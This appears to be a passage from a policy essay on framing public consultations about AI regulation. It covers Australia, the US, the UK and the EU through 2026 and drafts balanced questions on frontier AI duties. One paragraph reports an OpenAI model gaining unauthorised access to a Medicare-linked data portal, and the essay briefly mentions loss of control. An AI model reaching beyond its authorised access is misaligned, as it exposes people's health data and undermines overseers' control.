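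The consultation ran for a month, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). Few of the most vocal organisations seem to have rejected the premise outright. In its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), the AIIA, which represents information technology companies, supported "clear, risk-based regulations" that remained flexible enough for innovation. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, supported mandatory guardrails that apply before harm occurs. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2024) wanted the new legislation to build on existing laws and their enforcement.

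In December 2025 the government adopted none of the three options. According to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, it ruled out a standalone AI Act and decided not to make the guardrails mandatory. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* quotes the plan's commitment to build on existing "legal and regulatory frameworks". The sector-by-sector option would also have built on existing laws, but it would have added the guardrails to each one.

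Ministers chose "do nothing" even though the consultation paper did not list it as an option. This seems to contradict the prediction that an unlisted option rarely becomes the rule, but in the formal models the current law remains in force whenever a proposal fails, whether or not anyone has listed it. Because of the omission, the consultation gave ministers plenty of advice on how to legislate and much less on how well Australia would cope without legislation.

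Other events probably mattered more than the submissions. Labor won an election in May 2025 and a new minister took over the industry portfolio. In an interim report that August, the Productivity Commission recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government had checked existing laws for gaps. Ministers were also trying to attract investment in data centres.

The policy then reversed again. The law firm Lander & Rogers described the government's position as having "shifted markedly" between 2024 and 2025, with regulation back on the agenda in 2026. In July that year Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced new standards for AI, which he expected Parliament to pass early in 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*). The standards initially covered data centres and the use of copyright works in training. By October, when International Business Times' *Australia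 Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported on the consultation, they also covered the safety of frontier models.

Neely (2026) writes in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that the September consultation paper covers data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for frontier training, including incident reporting. As with the European Commission's copyright questionnaire, combining such different subjects in one bill could win support from people who care about only one of them.

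On 10 November Albanese went further and announced a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), frontier companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and use, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White also lists risk assessments and regular disclosures about companies' safety frameworks among the requirements.

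The immediate cause was a security breach in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI disclosed the breach in September. The government commissioned a rapid review and published the review's 18 recommendations on the day Albanese announced he had accepted them all. One was to consider mandatory reporting when a model misbehaves. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions wider unease after a string of hacking incidents involving AI companies.

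Independent evaluation resembles the tenth guardrail of 2024, under which developers, third parties or the government would have checked a system before release, so some of the 275 submissions may still be useful. But the new duties apply to a few frontier companies, whereas the guardrails would have covered employers, banks and hospitals that use AI in risky ways. The change therefore does little for a person whose job application an algorithm rejects. A consultation that asked about both high-risk settings and frontier models would have let respondents argue for regulating both.

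### Asking only about obstacles in the United States

In 2025 the US government asked the public an open question about AI policy, and later one that invited answers in only one direction. In January President Trump ordered officials to write an action plan to sustain American dominance in AI. In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which actions the plan should prioritize most. The request mentioned unnecessarily burdensome requirements, but it also listed about twenty topics for comment, including safety, privacy, energy and export controls. The office received more than 10,000 comments in five weeks.

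The plan that followed in July contained more than 90 actions. Many aimed to remove rules or speed up construction, but others covered testing models for national security risks and research into how models work. The goal of dominance had shaped the request, but respondents could still argue that safety served that goal.

One of the 90 actions was another request for information, about federal rules that hinder AI. The same office published it in September 2025 and gave people a month to reply. Officials asked which activities federal rules held back, which rules were responsible, and what waivers or changes would help, but they did not ask where a lack of rules was causing harm.

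Australia's 2024 paper had the opposite slant. It asked where existing laws had the greatest risk of gaps, but not which laws were unnecessary. A company that answered both consultations could truthfully describe an outdated rule to the Americans and a missing one to the Australians, and neither record would show how it weighed the two.

A one-directional question also affects who replies. Suppose 200 organisations know of a rule that needlessly blocks AI and another 200 know of a harmful gap. If 60% of the first group reply and only 10% of the second, officials receive 120 complaints about rules and 20 about gaps. About 86% of the replies then favour deregulation, although the organisations are evenly divided. Officials may also discount the replies about gaps, since Colson and Geeson found that British officials gave little weight to points outside the questions.

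That distortion matters only if officials treat the replies as a measure of opinion. The request was a reasonable way to find particular rules to fix, such as a requirement that assumes a human driver. An agency that wants to repeal such a rule must normally propose the repeal and take comments, so the rule's defenders get another chance to respond. The risk is that by then the rule's costs will be documented at length and nobody will have collected evidence of its benefits.

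By the autumn of 2026 the White House was asking frontier companies for outside audits and minimum safety controls. The 2025 question was also poor preparation for this, because a list of rules that slow AI down offers little help in designing either.

### Where frontier rules stand in December 2026

The four governments are at different stages, and the public has had very different opportunities to comment.

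| Government | Position in December 2026 | Who writes the options | Public consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding duties on frontier developers apply | Politicians set the main threshold; officials wrote the guidelines and outside experts the code | On the guidelines and the code, but not on the main threshold |
| Australia | Bill expected in early 2027 | Office of AI, in the prime minister's department | Paper published in September 2026 |
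| United Kingdom | International principles first, then perhaps a bill | Ministers and officials, then other G20 governments | On general AI principles in 2023, but not on the promised frontier bill |
| United States | Minimum standards for companies' internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | White House task force and the companies | None required by law for voluntary commitments |

Australia comes closest to an ordinary consultation. The Office of AI, set up on 15 July 2026, is responsible for designing the standards and turning them into law, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. But Albanese announced the regulator and its main duties while officials were still working on the bill, so respondents will have most influence on details such as which companies count as frontier developers and how quickly those developers must report an incident.

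In 2023 the UK government consulted on principles for existing regulators to apply to AI, and its *AI regulation* (2023) records the outcome. The plan relied on guidance and placed no new duties on developers of frontier models. In July 2024 the incoming Labour government promised to legislate for "the most powerful" models. Ministers planned to consult on a bill, but the consultation was repeatedly delayed.

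On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office, now under Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

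A good argument for this order is that frontier developers work across borders and a British law alone would bind few of them. The order also moves the choice of options into negotiations between governments, where drafts are usually confidential. If the G20 agrees on those four subjects, British officials will probably treat them as the objectives of any later bill. A respondent who wants something else, such as licences for training the largest models, would then have to argue against a text that Britain had already signed. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which could decide much of this before a consultation opens.

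The American process is the least open. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title itself frames the subject. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that federal agencies must now call all AI "Super Intelligence", although the legal definition has not changed. Readers unaware of this might think the accord concerned only machines far beyond human ability.

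Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Because the commitments are voluntary, the Administrative Procedure Act does not require the White House to publish a draft or answer comments. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about a related voluntary framework that gives the government early access to new models.

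The order of the two deadlines could affect the standards. The six companies should have chosen auditors and agreed on what those auditors will examine before officials finish the standards. The easiest minimum standard to adopt would be one that all six already meet, and people outside the companies and the White House would not see it until it was finished.

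## How a consultation on frontier AI safety could be designed

British ministers have still not held the consultation on a frontier AI bill that they planned in 2024, so officials have had time to think about how to run it. They can learn a good deal from the two copyright consultations, but frontier AI is harder to consult on.

### How frontier AI differs from copyright

Almost nobody outside a few companies knows what an unreleased model can do, whereas a novelist who replied to the copyright paper knew whether AI was affecting their own sales. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November METR, a non-profit that Anthropic had allowed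 to assess its models, found that those models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Ordinary respondents could not have supplied or checked this information.

Writers and musicians also had trade bodies and collecting societies to speak for them. The people at risk from frontier AI have no equivalent, because a cyberattack or a loss of control could harm almost anyone. People are often unaware that even today's AI systems are affecting them, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Developers would probably be the best-organised respondents, and they also hold most of the evidence.

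The subject can change while a consultation is open. The 2024 copyright consultation ran for ten weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He suggested either limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or blocking models that reach a set level of capability without matching safeguards. Eleven weeks later he preferred the second method, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. A ten-week consultation based on the September essay would have been out of date within days of closing.

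How extreme an option looks also depends on the options listed with it. In June Amodei wanted governments to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he also wanted them to be able to stop training runs inside companies, which Parekh calls "something close to a license to train". This power looks drastic in a list of voluntary codes, but moderate next to a complete stop to training new models, which some AI company staff want.

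### The same question, drafted twice

Suppose a government without a frontier AI law wants to know what duties to place on developers. An official in a hurry might write:

> Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and voluntary commitments are no longer enough. We propose that companies training models with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess the risks, pay for outside testing and report incidents. Do you agree with our preferred option?

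Respondents would answer on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". This example is realistic because British ministers dismissed the status quo and asked for agreement in much the same way in 2024, and the EU uses 10²⁵ operations as its threshold for systemic risk.

A more balanced draft would describe the present position and then offer a list:

> Companies that develop the most capable AI models currently decide how to test them and when to release them, subject to general law. Which of these options should the government adopt? Tick every option you support, then rank them.

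| Option | What would happen | Argument for | Argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments (current position) | Companies write and follow their own safety rules | Companies can update the rules quickly as models change | Nobody can penalise a company that breaks them |
| Mandatory risk assessment with outside testing | Companies assess their most capable models, and independent testers check them | Outsiders may find dangers that a company missed or played down | Fixed costs are harder for small companies to bear |
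| Power to block training or release | A public agency could order a company to stop training a model or to withhold it | A company could not go ahead with inadequate safeguards | The agency could block a useful model by mistake or for political reasons |
| Agreed capability limits | Companies could not go beyond a set level of capability until they had shown adequate safeguards | Safety research would have time to catch up | Experts have not agreed how to measure capability or where to set the limit |
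| Another option | Please describe it | | |

### Where the options come from

The first option is to keep the current voluntary commitments, which AI companies signed at the White House in September. The next two options come from Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks legislators to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies. According to Parekh, Amodei wants the power to block models to follow a defined procedure, so that officials cannot use it arbitrarily or in secret.

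Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed the capability limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve. They would measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested this measure the week before, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

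Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Officials would have to settle these points or ask about them. Amodei also favours capability thresholds but wants a public agency to enforce them, whereas OpenAI's leaders do not mention a role for government. The draft therefore needs a follow-up question about who should enforce any limits.

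David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, argues against mandatory testing. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb its fixed costs while the makers of small custom models cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises the plan from the other side and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown.

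Both criticisms are reasons not to take the options only from AI companies, which are quick to offer them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), one frontier developer published a complete framework in June, the day after a White House executive order on AI, while the US government was still looking for an approach. A government that starts from such a framework lets the developer set the agenda.

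### Reasons for the wording

The balanced draft avoids agree/disagree questions because they inflate agreement. It also gives every option one sentence for and one against, unlike the 2024 copyright paper, which described the government's preferred option at much greater length than the status quo. People who read both sentences should be less swayed by either, as in Druckman's experiments. An official could ask a supporter and an opponent of each option to approve its row in the draft.

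The options include the current position because Australia's 2024 paper left it out and ministers later chose it. Calling it "current" will probably attract some extra support, as similar labels did in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, but respondents need to know what happens if nothing changes. The draft does not describe the current position as "no longer enough", because the consultation is partly meant to find out whether that is true.

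The option names describe who would do what. "Emergency brake" and "government veto" could both refer to the power to block training, but the first would probably win more support. The opening sentence leaves out catastrophe for a similar reason, and respondents can already consider the danger from the arguments in the table.

Respondents can tick several options because the options are compatible. A person might want both outside testing and a power to block, and a single-answer form would hide this. Asking respondents to rank the options, as the 2021 copyright paper did, shows their second choices. Half of the online forms should list the options from mildest to strictest and half in reverse, because people tend to favour answers near the top of a list. "Another option" stays at the end, but an open question before the list would collect ideas that people had before they saw the government's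 options.

### An open call and published rejections

The government should ask for ideas before it settles the list of options, because better wording cannot add an option that officials never thought of. Lisa Nandy told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the working groups set up after the copyright consultation were finding "a broad consensus forming in the middle" in place of "two very antagonistic poles". Ministers had a reason to present the talks favourably, and two months later they still had no solution. But if they had held the talks first, they might have learned about the opt-out's problems before making it their preferred option.

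Members of the public can also propose options. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) gave people short stories about harm from AI in the news media, set in the United States five years in the future. They asked who could prevent the harm and what that person or organisation should do. Probably about 40 participants made twelve suggestions each. The researchers merged duplicates and removed ideas that could not become policy, which left 228. A different group then rated how far they agreed with each idea and how urgent it was.

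The method produces a wide list cheaply and records both the proposed action and who would take it, which matters when Amodei and OpenAI's leaders disagree mainly about who should enforce the rules. But the researchers shaped the list by combining "Congress" and "Federal Government" into "Government", and a consultation on frontier AI might need to keep such bodies separate. A language model wrote the stories, which were about the media, so the results don't show whether people can suggest useful rules for training runs.

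An open call should also ask every frontier developer the same factual questions, such as which tests it runs and how often those tests find a serious problem. Officials could then publish the answers, with security details removed, alongside comments from outside testers, so that respondents would not have to rely only on each company's own account.

When officials drop an idea, they should publish it with the reason, as the Supreme Court said Haringey should have done. They might well drop a general pause and a cap on computing power. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He now prefers capability thresholds to a cap because they reward companies for making models safer. Publishing the reasons would let supporters of either idea challenge them. If many replies to the open call asked for a pause, the government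 should put it on the list, even though that would make the power to block look more moderate.

### Separate duties and ranges of numbers

Anthropic (2026) groups testing, outside evaluators, disclosure and accountability to government into one set of obligations. This grouping may be sensible as law but makes a poor consultation question. Suppose 80% of respondents support reporting incidents, 70% support outside testing and 40% support evaluators working inside companies. If people reject any package that contains a duty they oppose, support for a package of all three could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The government might conclude that the public opposed regulation even though large majorities supported two of the three duties.

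A consultation option can also combine a popular proposal with an unpopular one. The developer's framework that the Institute for Security and Technology describes would write several states' AI safety laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. By contrast, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling". An American consultation should therefore ask separately what the duties should be and whether states may go further.

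Officials should take similar care with numbers, which can anchor people's answers. Amodei recommends that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. If a quarter of the gap between two proposals carries over to people's answers, as in the anchoring experiments, naming 90 days rather than 14 would raise the average answer by about 19 days. Officials could instead offer a choice of no wait, 14, 30, 60 or 90 days, plus a blank box for other answers. They should also explain that the 14-day wait is an experiment that stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that a longer wait gives testers more time but puts a company further behind any rivals that don't wait.

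The threshold that decides which companies must follow the rules needs the same treatment. Anthropic's June framework would apply above 10²⁵ operations, but only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). These size tests would answer part of Sacks's objection, but safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A consultation paper could list several thresholds and say which companies each would cover, so that respondents could judge the consequences.

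### Results by group

An overall percentage would mean little when a few companies would bear most of the duties. Officials should publish each frontier developer's answer by name and report percentages separately for smaller developers, businesses that adapt models, safety researchers, campaign groups and individuals. They should also report employees' answers separately from their employers'. In July, 1,134 staff at AI companies signed a letter calling for government help to pace AI development, and some of them might answer differently from their companies.

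### Surveys and citizens' assemblies

Even a well-designed consultation gathers views only from people who choose to reply, so a government that wants to know what the public thinks should also survey a random sample. With 1,000 people, the result would usually be within three percentage points of the figure for the whole population. Most people in the sample will have thought little about frontier AI, though, so small changes in wording could affect their answers more than a trade association's.

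A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people time to think. Organisers select members by lottery to reflect the population, let them question experts, and ask them to make recommendations together. In 2019 researchers ran two citizens' juries, which are smaller assemblies, on whether AI systems should be able to explain their decisions even if this made them less accurate. The 36 jurors favoured accuracy in health care, for example in diagnosing strokes. In recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. A survey that asked only whether AI should explain its decisions would have missed this distinction. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked 50 people to consider biometric technology such as facial recognition. They made 30 recommendations, including stronger laws and independent oversight.

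These examples suggest that people without technical training can give conditional answers about AI. They don't show that governments act on those answers, and neither group considered models that might escape human control. Small groups also measure public opinion imprecisely. A 150-member assembly's vote could easily differ from another random group's by eight percentage points.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. Supporters of Citizens' Track on AI campaign for similar bodies in international AI governance, where Britain now wants to settle its principles first. Nobody has yet tested Landemore's idea, but such an assembly would be well suited to considering how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's leaders themselves say that society must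 decide this, and the answer depends on values as much as technical knowledge. Asking an assembly to choose a specific number of training operations would be a worse use of its time.

Framing affects assemblies too, because someone chooses the question, the briefing papers and the experts. This is a particular problem for frontier AI, since many of the people who understand the models best work for the companies that build them. Members should be able to call their own witnesses and rewrite the question.

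### Testing the wording

Officials can check the effect of a wording with a split test, which randomly shows each person one of two versions. Suppose the versions are identical except that one says the government currently prefers mandatory risk assessment with outside testing. If half of the people who don't see that sentence choose that policy, officials may want to know whether adding the sentence raises that share to 60%.

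Some difference will arise by chance. With *n* people in each group, the standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance differences, is

√[(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / *n*] = 0.7 / √*n*

The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors for officials to have an 80% chance (the power) of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the power. So 0.10 must equal 2.8 × 0.7 / √*n*, which gives *n* = 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so officials need about 390 respondents per version, or 780 in total.

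Detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,565 respondents per version, four times as many as a ten-point difference. Australia's 2024 consultation on AI guardrails had 275 published submissions, enough to detect a difference of about 17 points. The British copyright consultation had over 10,000 online replies, which could have been enough to detect a difference of about three points. Campaigns make the test less sensitive. If half of respondents tick whatever a campaigner recommends, a ten-point effect among the others shrinks to five points overall.

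Officials should be careful about hiding the government's preference from half the respondents in a live consultation. Courts expect respondents to have enough information to reply intelligently, so this test could invite a legal challenge. A representative survey of 2,000 people beforehand would avoid the problem and detect differences of about six percentage points. On the live form, officials could still vary the order of the options and other features that leave everyone with the same information.

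### Objections

A government that has a preference should publish it with its reasons and say what evidence would change its mind. Hiding a preference doesn't remove it, as Canada's copyright consultation suggests. But the government can state its preference after the question rather than in it, and can still describe every option evenly. If it has no workable version of its preferred option, as Nandy admitted about the copyright opt-out, it should say that too.

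A list of five options is no longer than the Green Book's usual shortlist, but it can still make it less clear who is responsible for the decision. Ministers can usually find some support for whatever they do, and respondents cannot easily tell which option ministers are serious about. To keep responsibility clear, the government could state in the paper which minister will decide and by what criteria, and later explain its choice against each option. More options may also push people towards the current position, as adding a second drug did with the doctors in Redelmeier and Shafir's study. Letting people tick several options should reduce that effect, because they don't have to choose between two good ones.

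The hardest objection is that dangerous models may appear before a consultation ends. Citizens' assemblies take time. The European Union's panel on democratic resilience, of about 150 members, needed three months to produce its 23 recommendations, according to AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). But skipping consultation doesn't guarantee speed. American politicians passed no new laws on the subject in the eleven weeks between Amodei's two essays, although no consultation was delaying them.

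Governments can also act first and consult while a temporary rule is in force. A minister could immediately require companies to report serious incidents, then spend the following months consulting on a power to block training. The temporary rule would become the status quo and gain support for that reason alone, so it should expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. If a new model or a serious incident changes the facts before the consultation closes, officials can publish a short update and give people two more weeks to respond. This would take much less time than starting again after a court had found the consultation paper misleading.
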